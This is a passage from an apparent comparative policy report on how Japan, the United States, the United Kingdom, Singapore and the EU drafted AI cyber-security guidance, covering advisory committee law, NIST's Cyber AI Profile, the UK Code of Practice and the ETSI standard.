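Companies had their best chance to influence the text before the consultation. Fujitsu and Cisco objected to the short list of recommended tools and datasets. Fujitsu wanted to add open-source tools, and Cisco wanted the guidelines to describe what a good tool should do, because named tools soon go out of date. Officials replied that they had listed mainly tools discussed in the subcommittee, choosing major ones published by Japanese public bodies. A place in those discussions therefore helped determine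 what the guidelines recommend, though the beneficiaries here were two public institutes, AISI and NII.

The subcommittee's earlier decision was also part of the reason officials turned down Fujitsu's request for complete sample system prompts in January. The members had already discussed the question, and the text kept the samples somewhat abstract as a result of Tatsuya Mori's compromise in November.

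Officials had described the measures as examples in September, before any developer or provider testified, so the evidence does not show that company witnesses made the guidelines voluntary. The companies' testimony may have discouraged officials from asking for more, but comparing the versions cannot show whether it did.

The stronger objection is that AWS Japan could speak before the outline existed and again when the draft came out, while NACS could speak only at the end, when the ministry was prepared to make a dozen small edits. An earlier hearing, while officials were still phrasing their proposals as questions, would probably not have won NACS compulsory measures, but it might have won a few lines on warning customers.

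## The United States: advisory committees and open drafting

In the United States, Congress has regulated expert groups like Japan's subcommittee since 1972. The federal advisory committee whose work was closest to AI security produced only a few pages on AI before it lost all its members in January 2025. Most detailed US guidance comes from the standards agency NIST, whose staff draft it in public and do not need an advisory committee.

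### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that a president or an agency sets up or controls to get collective advice. Congress wanted common rules for a practice that was already widespread. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2011) describes the committees' usual purpose as bringing together experts who often disagree. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, reissued the detailed rules in December 2025 as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025).

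A committee cannot meet until its agency has filed a charter with Congress. The charter states the committee's purpose, its yearly cost, the expertise its members need, and the official who will receive its advice. The committee ends after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets a different term. An agency that creates a committee on its own initiative must also publish an argument that the committee is essential and that no cheaper source could supply the same advice.

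A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced". When an agency chooses members, it should consider which groups the advice could affect and search widely for people with those groups' points of view. Doing so would mean considering a consumer organisation, but not necessarily appointing one. The agency must also check members for conflicts of interest and protect the committee's independence from special interests and from the official who appointed the members.

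The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may submit a written statement. To close a meeting, the head of the agency must state in writing which legal exemption applies. The chair certifies detailed minutes within 90 days. A federal official calls or approves every meeting, normally approves the agenda, attends throughout and can end the meeting. These powers give American officials by law much of the control that Japanese officials had in practice.

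Most of these rules do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee and not to the agency. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), an earlier version of the rules, explained that a group either is an advisory committee and must meet every requirement, or is not one and must meet none. However, a subcommittee must meet in public if its parent adopts its advice without deliberating on it.

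Suppose an American agency wanted a subcommittee of ten specialists to study prompt injection. If most of them came from outside the parent committee, as eight of the ten did in Japan, the agency would usually have to justify the subcommittee as it would a new committee. The specialists could then work in private for months, provided the parent committee discussed their draft at a public meeting before it went to the agency. If they offered the draft directly to the agency, as the Japanese members did to their ministry, they would have to open their own meetings to the public.

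American law therefore requires the last step to be public but allows a committee to keep the earlier steps private. Japan has no such law, but its ministry published minutes of the subcommittee's discussions.

### The CISA committee's advice on AI

In June 2021, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a Cybersecurity Advisory Committee for its civilian cyber-security agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the charter filed by CISA (2023), the agency's director appoints up to 35 members, and at least one meeting a year must be open to the public. Under the committee's bylaws (CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, 2023), members develop recommendations at the director's request, so the agency sets the questions, much as officials did in Tokyo.

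*2024 Annual Report*, by the committee's chair and vice-chair (Green and DeWalt, 2024), records 61 subcommittee meetings that year and only three meetings of the full committee, each with a public and a closed session. Most of the work behind the year's 19 recommendations therefore took place where the open-meeting rules did not apply.

CISA's *Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2024) lists five subcommittees, two of which had instructions that mentioned AI. The group on "secure by design", which means that manufacturers build security in from the start, was supposed to advise software makers that were adding AI to their products and consider how buyers of AI could demand better security. Its report, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Secure By Design* (2024), contains no recommendation on AI. The members concentrated on economics and found little evidence for some common claims, such as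 that fixing a flaw during design is 100 times cheaper than fixing it later. Green and DeWalt nevertheless wrote that the committee had fully addressed every part of its tasks.

The other group, the Technical Advisory Council, did give advice on AI. Jeff Moss of the hacker conference DEF CON chaired it, and its main subject was open-source software, which anyone may inspect, use and change. The last of its four questions was how CISA could make openly released AI systems more secure and protect people from the misuse of models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are widely available.

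The members' answer, in the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Open Source Security* (2024), was a check for AI models like one already used for some open-source programs. A user can rebuild those programs from source code and check that the result is identical to the published version. For an AI model, the developer would keep a copy of the training data and publish its hash, a short string computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor with access to the data could later recompute the hash and compare the two. If researchers discovered poisoned material in a data source, good records would also help them find every model trained on it.

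A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the stored data since the developer published the hash, but it doesn't show that the data was clean at the start or that the developer trained the model only on that data.

The council also recommended fuller use of data cards and model cards, standard summaries of what a dataset or model contains and how it performs. It wanted CISA to support exempting researchers from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. Companies can use that ban to keep researchers out of their models. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and the Department of Justice had already suggested clarifying that the existing exemption covers good-faith security research on AI.

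The recommendation has little in common with the Japanese guidelines. It does not cover prompt injection or access rights, and it leaves the question about misuse unanswered. It is more specific about where a model and its data come from, whereas the Japanese ministry mainly tells providers to read the supplier's disclosures. After reports that workers in Kenya had labelled data for less than two dollars an hour, the council also suggested that the cards record the origin of data, as fair-trade labels do for coffee. Japanese officials would probably have ruled this ethical concern out of scope.

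The full committee considered the report on 11 October 2024. According to the minutes of the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2025), the drafts were available to the public, but nobody asked to comment. The 16 members present included people from a railway, a carmaker, a hospital group and a school security organisation, a wider range of industries than in the Japanese group. None came from a consumer organisation. Two worked for Google, which had created the data cards and model cards that the report recommended. The report also criticised these cards because outsiders cannot verify the information in them.

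The minutes describe discussions of the reports on critical infrastructure and on secure by design. For the technical report, they contain only Moss's summary and the vote to approve it. If the minutes are complete, the technical report received very little of the public deliberation that the law relies on.

CISA answered the committee's advice in writing. In one set of replies, CISA (2024) accepted a group of recommendations but declined to create a new committee of chief executives, because existing industry councils served the purpose. Another set, from CISA (2024), dealt with 27 recommendations from the technical subcommittee under a single heading, which makes it harder to tell what the agency intended to do about each.

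### The dismissals of January 2025

CISA had had just over three months to act on the AI advice when Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* quotes his memo, which cited the misuse of resources and the need to put national security first. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a spokesperson who said more bluntly that the department would not tolerate committees that tried to undermine its security mission or the president's agenda.

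A senator objected in a 29 January letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). The senator accepted that every president may choose advisers, but argued that dismissing everyone before replacements were ready would interrupt security work and delay legally required activities. The senator asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint others quickly.

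The memo removed the CISA committee's members but did not abolish the committee. On 12 March, DHS gave notice that it was closing its discretionary committees, which an agency may end on its own authority. The notice probably did not cover the CISA committee, because Congress had provided for it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. But the committee's two-year charter, filed in May 2023, would have expired in May 2025 unless renewed. At the end of August 2025, CISA's web page for the committee still showed the 2023 charter as the latest. No new charter or appointments seem to have followed, so the committee may still exist in law but have no members.

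The Federal Advisory Committee Act offers little protection against this. Unless a statute provides otherwise, members serve for as long as the appointing authority wants them. The rules on balance and openness apply while a committee exists, but they do not require an agency to keep its members. Other departments made different choices. At the Department of Commerce, NIST's board of outside advisers, the *Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board*, still had members in fiscal year 2026, including one whose term runs to January 2030.

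### How NIST wrote the Cyber AI Profile

NIST published the concept paper for its Cyber AI Profile in February 2025, a few weeks after DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees. The profile did not depend on such a committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover workshops and similar meetings where an agency seeks individual opinions rather than a collective recommendation. NIST can therefore consult thousands of people this way without a charter or a balanced membership, and its staff decide what to do with the advice.

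A profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security goals for any organisation, to one field. NIST had already made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages that led to the preliminary draft.

| Date | Stage | What outsiders could do |
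|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concept paper | Respond to the idea of a profile |
| April 2025 | Public workshop | Discuss its scope and possible uses |
| August and September 2025 | Three public working sessions | Suggest priorities, with one focus area per session |
| 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Comment until 30 January 2026 |
| 14 January 2026 | Planned workshop | Discuss the preliminary draft |
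| During 2026 | Planned initial public draft | Comment on a more developed text |

More than 6,500 people joined the community of interest, which ran alongside these stages. NIST published its reflections on the April workshop, including the gaps participants saw in current practice, and posted materials from the working sessions.

NIST released the preliminary draft ten days before Japan's consultation opened and left far more undecided. Japan had already fixed the structure of its guidance when the public first saw a draft for comment. NIST asked readers whether the topics were sufficient, whether to present the three focus areas together or separately, and whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use. It also asked which other guidelines to cite and asked commenters to explain their suggestions.

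In its notice to reviewers, NIST also asked people to disclose any patent that a company would have to use to follow the guidance, and said it might require the owner to license the patent for free or on reasonable terms. This stops a company from steering public guidance towards a method it owns and then charging whatever it likes.

Open drafting still leaves a few people in control of the text. Two of the preliminary draft's nine authors work for NIST. The other seven are from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, though one has since left. MITRE's staff are named as authors on the draft, whereas Japan's contractor supplied research.

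NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with an initial public draft in 2026. Cuthill said that the new draft would refine the content and link more outside resources to the framework. The final profile will come after that.

### Control overlays and AI data centres

The profile helps an organisation decide which security goals to put first. NIST has been developing a companion series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), that covers the security measures themselves. The overlays build on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, such as rules on who may access a system. Each overlay selects the controls that matter most in a particular setting and adapts them to it. The series is therefore closer to Japan's technical annex than the profile is. In December 2025, Megas and colleagues described the series as still in development.

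NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, began with a political instruction, as the Japanese guidelines did. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, NIST compared these centres with high-performance computing systems and looked for threats that existing security practice might miss. For example, when developers train a single model at several sites, an attacker may be able to intercept data on the public networks between them. Attackers may also use large-scale automated querying to copy a model, a form of the model extraction that the Japanese ministry also describes.

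The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its customers and the owners of the models, but assigns most of the measures to operators. It leaves out buildings, power, cooling and staff, which NIST will cover in a related project. NIST took comments on this initial public draft until 25 September 2026 and intends it as groundwork for later guidelines, so operators will probably wait some time for finished advice.

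The commentary also suggests who takes part in open drafting. It urges companies to respond so that the final text gives them enough flexibility about their duties, and says NIST is usually receptive. A company with lawyers who follow every draft can respond to each of NIST's invitations to comment, while a consumer group with a small staff may manage only one.

### The unpublished White House framework

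In 2026, according to a column in Semafor, the White House talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing the cyber-security risks of the most capable AI models, but it does not plan to publish the details. The government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The column also cites a Politico report that the assessments would cover only the leading American products and exempt cheaper ones.

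A framework for assessing models is largely about what a model could help someone do to other people's systems, rather than how to protect a company's chatbot. The framework still affects how developers prepare a model for release, but companies that were not in the discussions cannot learn from it what the government expects.

The columnist gives two reasons to accept the secrecy. First, the assessments could show the government early what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which it would have good reason to keep from rivals. Second, the columnist argues that the science is too immature for the government to have a developed method to hide, and compares it to aviation in the 1920s, when decades of accidents and research had yet to shape the safety rules. Developers could also train a model to pass a test if they knew its contents, although this argument for secrecy is weaker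 when two of the main developers helped to discuss the framework.

Some AI safety advocates reply that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. If outsiders cannot read the framework, they cannot judge whether the government is able to assess these models. Researchers cannot point out a missing threat, which Fujitsu and Salesforce were able to do with Japan's draft. Smaller developers also cannot tell whether the rules favour the two companies that the White House consulted.

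The critics have the better case on the framework itself. If its methods are undeveloped, publishing them would reveal little and might improve them. Any strategically valuable information from the assessments is mostly in the results and the attack techniques. The White House could withhold those and still publish which models it assesses, who carries out the tests and what happens when a model does badly.

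Partial secrecy of this kind is already common. Japan's ministry withheld some threat cases and test results but published the guidelines. An American agency may close an advisory meeting if it gives a legal reason. The Act probably does not apply to the White House discussions, since it exempts meetings with small groups that do not meet regularly or make collective recommendations. So the White House can probably consult two companies without giving the public notice, minutes or a reason for secrecy.

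### Open drafting and a ten-person subcommittee compared

Japan's process was faster. The ministry published finished guidelines about six months after the subcommittee first met, while NIST took ten months to go from a concept paper to a preliminary draft. NIST had a bigger task, with three focus areas and some 70 pages of tables, but it had no equivalent of the cabinet's deadline and chose to consult several times. The practical delay was less than the difference in timing, because American companies could start using the draft in December 2025, at the risk that NIST would change it.

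NIST's process was open to more people, and at a more useful stage. Under a similar process, Japan's consumer association NACS could have asked, before a draft existed, for advice on warning customers. But participants in an open process select themselves, and many will have an employer who pays for their time. The law requires a fair balance of views on a committee but not at a workshop. NIST could therefore hear from thousands of engineers and very few of the people who use their products, and the figure of 6,500 would not show this.

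Advice is easier to trace through a small committee. Anyone can follow Mitsuaki Akiyama's argument about denial of service from the October minutes to the final Japanese report, and the ministry replied to almost every comment on its draft. The main gap in the Japanese record comes after the subcommittee's last meeting.

Megas and colleagues thank the participants in NIST's workshop and working sessions only as a group, so readers of the draft cannot tell whose advice led to a particular passage. Anyone can request the comments on the draft under the Freedom of Information Act, but the comments alone don't show whether NIST accepted them. A list of comments with a decision and a short reason for each, like the one Japan's ministry published, would solve most of this problem while keeping the process open to everyone.

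## The United Kingdom: agency authors, a call for views and a standards committee

British guidance on AI security passed through three organisations in about two years. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote guidelines with its American counterpart, CISA. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed them into a Code of Practice, and the European standards body ETSI turned the Code into a standard. None of them relied on a small appointed panel like Japan's.

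| Date | Text | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Joint guidelines | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner agencies |
| 15 May 2024 | Draft Code of Practice and call for views | DSIT |
| 31 January 2025 | Final Code of Practice | DSIT |
| 15 April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI |
| December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | National standards organisations, by vote |

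### Who wrote the 2023 guidelines

The NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published the guidelines less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. According to its *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC led the work and developed the text with CISA, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. These 23 bodies came from 18 countries, not the 22 nations reported in the headline of AFCEA's *AI Cybersecurity*.

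It is unclear how much the other 21 wrote. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* lists them as publishers, and its disclaimer refers to "authoring agencies". But the NCSC announced only that they would "endorse and co-seal" the text, meaning they would put their names and emblems on it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) describes it as a product led by the British centre, and New Zealand's NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) gives a similar account. Most likely, the two lead agencies wrote nearly all of it and the others could comment before signing.

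The guidelines also list 17 organisations as contributors. Eleven are technology companies or their subsidiaries, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The others are universities and research institutes, such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* also names Amazon, which is missing from the copy of the guidelines on an FBI website. The list includes no consumer organisations, and no banks, hospitals or manufacturers that would be affected by the advice as customers.

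The launch announcements mention no public draft and do not say what any contributor asked for. The British and American agencies published no record comparable to the minutes from Tokyo.

There is little sign that the companies softened the text. Under it, providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, whereas the Japanese ministry declined to decide who is responsible for a threat. But nobody can enforce the document, so companies risk little by accepting that responsibility.

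### What an endorsement is worth

Agencies that endorsed the guidelines took on almost no obligations. The recommendations are not binding, and the guidelines disclaim liability for any harm from using them. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W promised regular reviews on behalf of the NCSC and CISA only. The other agencies' endorsements still have some value, because a company in Chile or Nigeria can get the same advice from its government that a British company gets from its own.

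Endorsing the guidance did not stop Japan from writing its own. The Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat and the cyber-security centre NISC (since replaced by the National Cybersecurity Office) both signed. According to the Japanese software foundation SOFTIC, NISC announced its signature the next day and provided a provisional translation. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not sign, and two years later its subcommittee drafted a separate text.

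Researchers know little about how agencies coordinate joint publications. *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines nine joint warnings about cyber threats from November 2024 to August 2025 and records which of 41 agencies signed together. CISA and the FBI signed all nine. The NCSC, its Australian counterpart and the American NSA had each signed alongside 38 of the other 40 agencies. Canbaz and colleagues concluded that the network depends on a few agencies, and that cooperation on a subject could suffer if one of them lost interest in it.

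Their data cannot show who wrote the warnings, because they counted everyone who signed a document as an equal collaborator. They also took the warnings from CISA's own archive, which over-represents American agencies, and warnings are a different kind of document from design advice. Still, the pattern fits the 2023 guidelines, where two agencies did most of the organising and many others signed.

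Outsiders can influence this kind of guidance after publication. CISA and its partners issued general advice on secure software in April 2023, then revised it after hearing from hundreds of individuals, companies and non-profits. Eight more agencies signed the second edition.

Agency authors can also move quickly into a new subject. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published 30 pages of guidance on securing AI agents, as Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reported. Five weeks earlier, Japan's ministry had published its guidelines, which leave agents out. The agencies accepted a smaller coalition this time, made up of five countries that already share intelligence.

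### The draft Code and the research behind it

The 2023 guidelines describe what a careful provider does (for example, "you model the threats to your system") but do not separate requirements from suggestions. DSIT wanted a text that a company could check itself against. Its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary Code of Practice based on the guidelines. DSIT would then take the code to a standards body as the basis for a global standard.

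DSIT had commissioned several studies to support the proposal. One assessed how attackers could exploit weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life, and another mapped existing research. A survey asked 350 British organisations how they protected their AI. The department published these three with the draft so that readers could check its evidence. It also commissioned a review of recommendations from industry and other governments, and used the results to list, beside each principle, earlier documents that covered the same subject. Officials compared the Code with other policy options in an annex.

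The draft had 12 principles, each divided into provisions. "Shall" marked a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" or "could" a possibility. The Code is voluntary, but a company that wants to follow it is expected to meet at least every "shall". The lawyer Takayoshi Hojo asked for this kind of gradation in Tokyo but did not get it for the new defences. The gradation may also make the Code easier to use against a company after an incident, which was his other concern.

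Officials assigned the provisions to developers, to "system operators" who put AI into their own infrastructure, and to "data controllers". DSIT also included end-users, who had no duties under the draft, because the other three groups were supposed to inform and protect them.

### What 123 responses showed

The call for views was open to anyone for 12 weeks, until 9 August 2024. It drew 123 responses, 68 per cent of them from organisations. Of the organisations that gave a location, 54 per cent were in the United Kingdom and 26 per cent in North America. Responses also came from Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the individuals who responded were security professionals, other IT professionals or academics. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives the results for each question.

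| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary Code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you agree with the four groups? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Does the Code give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Should the Code include anything else? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Do you agree with the analysis of alternatives? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |
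| Would the Code have costs or other impacts for your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Support for including each of the 12 principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Such high support is unsurprising, because few security professionals would oppose a principle such as training staff or securing the supply chain. Respondents disagreed about the wording. The principle on staff awareness had the support of 90 per cent of 107 respondents, but 58 of those supporters also answered the question about changes to the wording.

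Of the 11 per cent who rejected the overall plan, some thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted compulsory requirements immediately. DSIT declined to make the Code compulsory, citing the scale of support for its own approach.

The percentages also count a trade association as one respondent, the same as an individual, however many companies it represents. In its single response, techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, told the department that most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. A simple count of responses is therefore a poor measure of how much of the industry supported the plan.

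DSIT misread one of its own results, writing that "a majority" had found the Code detailed enough when the figure was 45 per cent. It then gave this support as a reason for not adding more detailed sub-provisions, which the result did not justify. Even among those who answered yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT responded by commissioning Kainos, an IT company, to write a separate implementation guide aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. That was a sensible remedy, because examples in a guide are easier to update than provisions in a code.

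The summary of written comments is harder to assess. Officials called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15 per cent of those answering a question raised it. Some follow-up questions had as few as 27 answers, so five people could be enough. DSIT acknowledged that many themes came from a small number of responses.

### How the Code changed

The final Code has 13 principles, including a new one on the end of a system's life, when a developer passes a model or its training data to someone else or shuts the system down. Respondents had asked for this principle, which also brought the Code into line with an international definition of the AI lifecycle.

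The department changed the term "data controllers" to "data custodians" because data protection law already gives "data controller" a specific meaning. It widened "developer" to include people who adapt an existing model. It added the term "affected entities" for people and technologies that an AI system affects indirectly.

Officials changed provisions under every original principle and made some stricter. The draft had only recommended that developers release cryptographic hashes, which let others check whether a component is authentic, but developers now have to release them. This is close to the check on training data that CISA's advisory committee proposed in October 2024. The provision on guidance for end-users also went from "should" to "shall". The British Code is for much the same companies as the Japanese guidelines, but DSIT treated informing users as part of those companies' work,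 as the consumer association NACS wanted Japan's ministry to do.

Other provisions became weaker. The draft required organisations to review their security training material at least every six months, but the final version sets no interval. A general duty to test security and a provision on using independent testers replaced detailed requirements on red teaming, after respondents pointed out that no agreed international framework existed. The requirement to be able to restore a system to a known good state became a recommendation.

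The public had much more effect on this text than on the Japanese guidelines, where 134 comments led to 12 edits. The British draft was at an earlier stage, and DSIT had asked about each principle separately. The Japanese replies are easier to trace, because DSIT explained its changes without saying who had asked for them.

### ETSI's committee

DSIT had planned to submit the revised Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, in September 2024, but did not publish it until 31 January 2025. It chose ETSI because the institute gives industry "a key role", publishes its standards free of charge and usually works quickly. Some respondents had wanted DSIT to focus on other standards bodies. DSIT replied that it would keep following work at organisations such as ISO, where experts were preparing ISO/IEC 27090.

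ETSI's members, who pay to belong, include many companies as well as government departments, universities and research bodies, and their delegates do the drafting. The committee on securing AI, chaired by Scott Cadzow, took contributions from government bodies, international organisations and specialists in AI and cyber security, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Such committees normally work by consensus and vote if they cannot reach it.

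The committee can approve a technical specification by itself. It finished ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), numbered TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after DSIT published the Code. DSIT had made this easier by writing the Code in the form of a standard, with "shall" and "should", a section on scope and a glossary.

A European standard takes longer because national standards organisations have to collect comments in their own countries and then vote. Slovenia's catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows a draft dated September 2025 and a public enquiry that closed on 30 November. ETSI released the finished standard, EN 304 223, in December, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI therefore had a month at most to deal with the remaining comments and publish,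 so the enquiry probably changed little.

The formal announcement by ETSI (2026) followed on 14 January, so some accounts date the standard to 2026. At least two countries now use it as a national standard. Estonia's entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists it as valid from 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published it on 6 January. The Estonian entry lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports, so meeting it does not necessarily prove compliance with the AI Act.

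The text changed much less than its status. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* lists 13 principles and 72 trackable items in the April specification, arranged in five phases from design to end of life. The principles include managing risks and enabling human responsibility, both of which DSIT had added to the titles after the call for views, so the committee kept changes that the public had obtained in 2024. The European standard defines its scope more explicitly than the 2024 draft, which covered all AI technologies. It includes systems with deep neural networks, such as generative AI, and excludes systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

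### Was the longer route worth it?

ETSI describes EN 304 223 as the first "globally applicable" European standard for AI cyber security, and says that the national vote gives it broader international scope. Companies anywhere can use the standard, and a customer abroad can write it into a contract more easily than a British government code. National bodies in Europe also adopt it as their own, which no government had to do with the 2023 guidelines. But the vote was European, so the American, Japanese and Singaporean agencies that signed the guidelines had no national vote on the standard. It therefore has stronger formal backing than the guidelines in Europe, but weaker backing elsewhere.

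The European standard was released at the end of 2025, about 19 months after the draft Code of May 2024. That is roughly three times as long as the whole Japanese process took. British companies already had the 2023 guidelines and could adopt the Code from January 2025, so the delay mattered more to companies that wanted a standard they could cite abroad. It also meant that the standard's structure still dated largely from the 2024 draft.

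The loss of openness is harder to avoid. Anyone could comment on the draft Code without paying, but only ETSI's members could take part in the committee's drafting. Outsiders could comment again during the national enquiries, but by then the text was nearly finished. Industry's key role at ETSI, which DSIT cited as an advantage, works against a consumer group that cannot spare a delegate. A company that lost an argument in the public consultation could raise it again in the committee, where changing "shall" to "should" would attract little attention.

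DSIT reduced this problem by consulting the public first, so the committee started from a text that outsiders had already helped to revise, and it kept the principles. For people without a seat on the committee, this order is better than Japan's, provided that someone compares the standard with the Code provision by provision. DSIT could make that easier by publishing its own comparison, with a reason for each difference.

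## Expert groups in Singapore, the European Union, India and China

Like Japan, the European Union and India appointed groups of experts. Singapore's cyber-security agency worked with practitioners on one of its two texts, and China gave the task to a permanent standards committee.

| | Singapore | European Union | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened the experts | Cyber Security Agency | Executive director of the cyber-security agency ENISA | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Standardization Administration |
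| How they were chosen | Not explained in the agency's announcements | Open call for applications | Appointed by the ministry | Already members of a permanent committee |
| What they were asked | Which practical measures suit the agency's principles | What threatens AI systems, and what to do about it | What is missing from India's governance of AI | What a generative AI service must do to be safe |
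| Main text | Guidelines and companion guide, October 2024 | Threat study, December 2020 | Report, January 2025; guidelines, November 2025 | Technical document, February 2024; national standard, April 2025 |
| Who could comment | Anyone | Official networks and ENISA's advisers | Anyone, on the January report | The public, on drafts of both texts |

### Singapore's practitioners

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), part of the Prime Minister's Office, divided its advice between two documents. It developed the guidelines itself, as a set of principles that should stay valid for a long time. It worked with people who build and defend AI systems on the companion guide, which collects practical measures. CSA's *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024) called the companion guide a "community-driven resource" that was neither mandatory nor prescriptive.

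This arrangement lets CSA update the measures as attacks change without revising the principles. Japan's ministry similarly divided its guidance into a main text and an annex, but it owns both and put them through the same consultation.

It is hard to tell how much the practitioners contributed. Neither the consultation notice nor the launch announcement names them or explains how CSA found them, so readers cannot tell from either document whether a measure came from a company that sells it. The minutes from Tokyo at least show who spoke for what.

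The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published drafts of the guidelines and companion guide on 31 July 2024 and invited foreign partners, companies, academics and the public to email comments over the next six and a half weeks. CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, security companies and professional associations, and mentions none from universities or consumer groups.

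The final texts came out on 15 October, a month after the deadline. CSA said the comments had helped it give clearer advice and align the documents better with international standards, but it did not say in the announcement which passages it had changed. Japan's ministry took almost twice as long after its consultation closed, presumably spending much of the extra time on individual replies.

CSA also saved time by building on foreign work. It had signed the joint British and American guidelines of 2023 and, unlike the Japanese subcommittee, used them as a base for its own. Its other sources were NIST's risk management framework, OWASP's list of machine-learning risks and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

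A year later, CSA held a consultation on a voluntary addendum about AI agents, which ran from 22 October to 31 December 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Agency opened consultation on addendum to guidelines and companion guide*. TechNode Global (2025) reported that the minister Josephine Teo announced it at Singapore International Cyber Week, the annual event where CSA had launched the first two texts. The event probably works as a deadline, as the end of the fiscal year did in Japan.

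The addendum appeared between the third and fourth meetings of Japan's subcommittee, which left agents out because it considered the topic too unsettled. CSA faced the same uncertainty but published a draft and allowed ten weeks for comments, longer than it had for the original guidelines. Using an addendum kept any mistakes about agents out of the main text, and Japan could have done the same.

### How ENISA formed its working group

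The executive director of ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, can form ad hoc working groups of experts where the agency's tasks require them, under Article 20(4) of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The director only has to inform the Management Board, whereas an American agency would have to file a charter before forming such a group.

ENISA used this power in March 2020 to recruit a group on AI security. Its call for applications, *Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was open to anyone with relevant expertise until 15 April. People could apply in any official EU language but needed enough English to join the discussions. ENISA's staff assessed the applications, and the executive director appointed the members, aiming for a balance between public authorities, companies, users and academics. In Japan, officials seem to have picked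 the members of their group without an open call.

The call covered several matters that the Japanese terms of reference do not mention. Members had to declare that they had no conflict of interest. The group was to last for up to a year unless ENISA extended it. Up to three members could serve as rapporteurs, who help edit and manage documents, for €450 a day and no more than €15,000 a year each, or about 33 days' work. Other members could claim only travel and living expenses. Paying rapporteurs makes it easier for people without a large employer to do substantial work, but very few could be paid.

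In other respects ENISA kept more control than the ministry did in Tokyo. Its staff chaired the group, acted as its secretariat and proposed its rules of procedure. Members had a duty of professional secrecy. The public could request documents under the EU's general access law, which has exceptions for security and commercial interests, among others, but the call did not require the group to publish minutes. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how the Japanese group reached its conclusions, although it was easier to apply for a place in the European one.

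The 15 members ENISA appointed were a more varied group than Japan's ten. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) lists six who worked for companies, including Airbus, the insurer AXA and Mastercard, and one who worked for the technology trade association DigitalEurope. Four came from public authorities, including the German and Dutch cyber-security agencies and Italy's data protection authority. Three were academics and one worked for a think-tank. The members had plenty of experience buying and using AI, but none came from a consumer organisation or a company known mainly for building AI models.

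### The 2020 threat study

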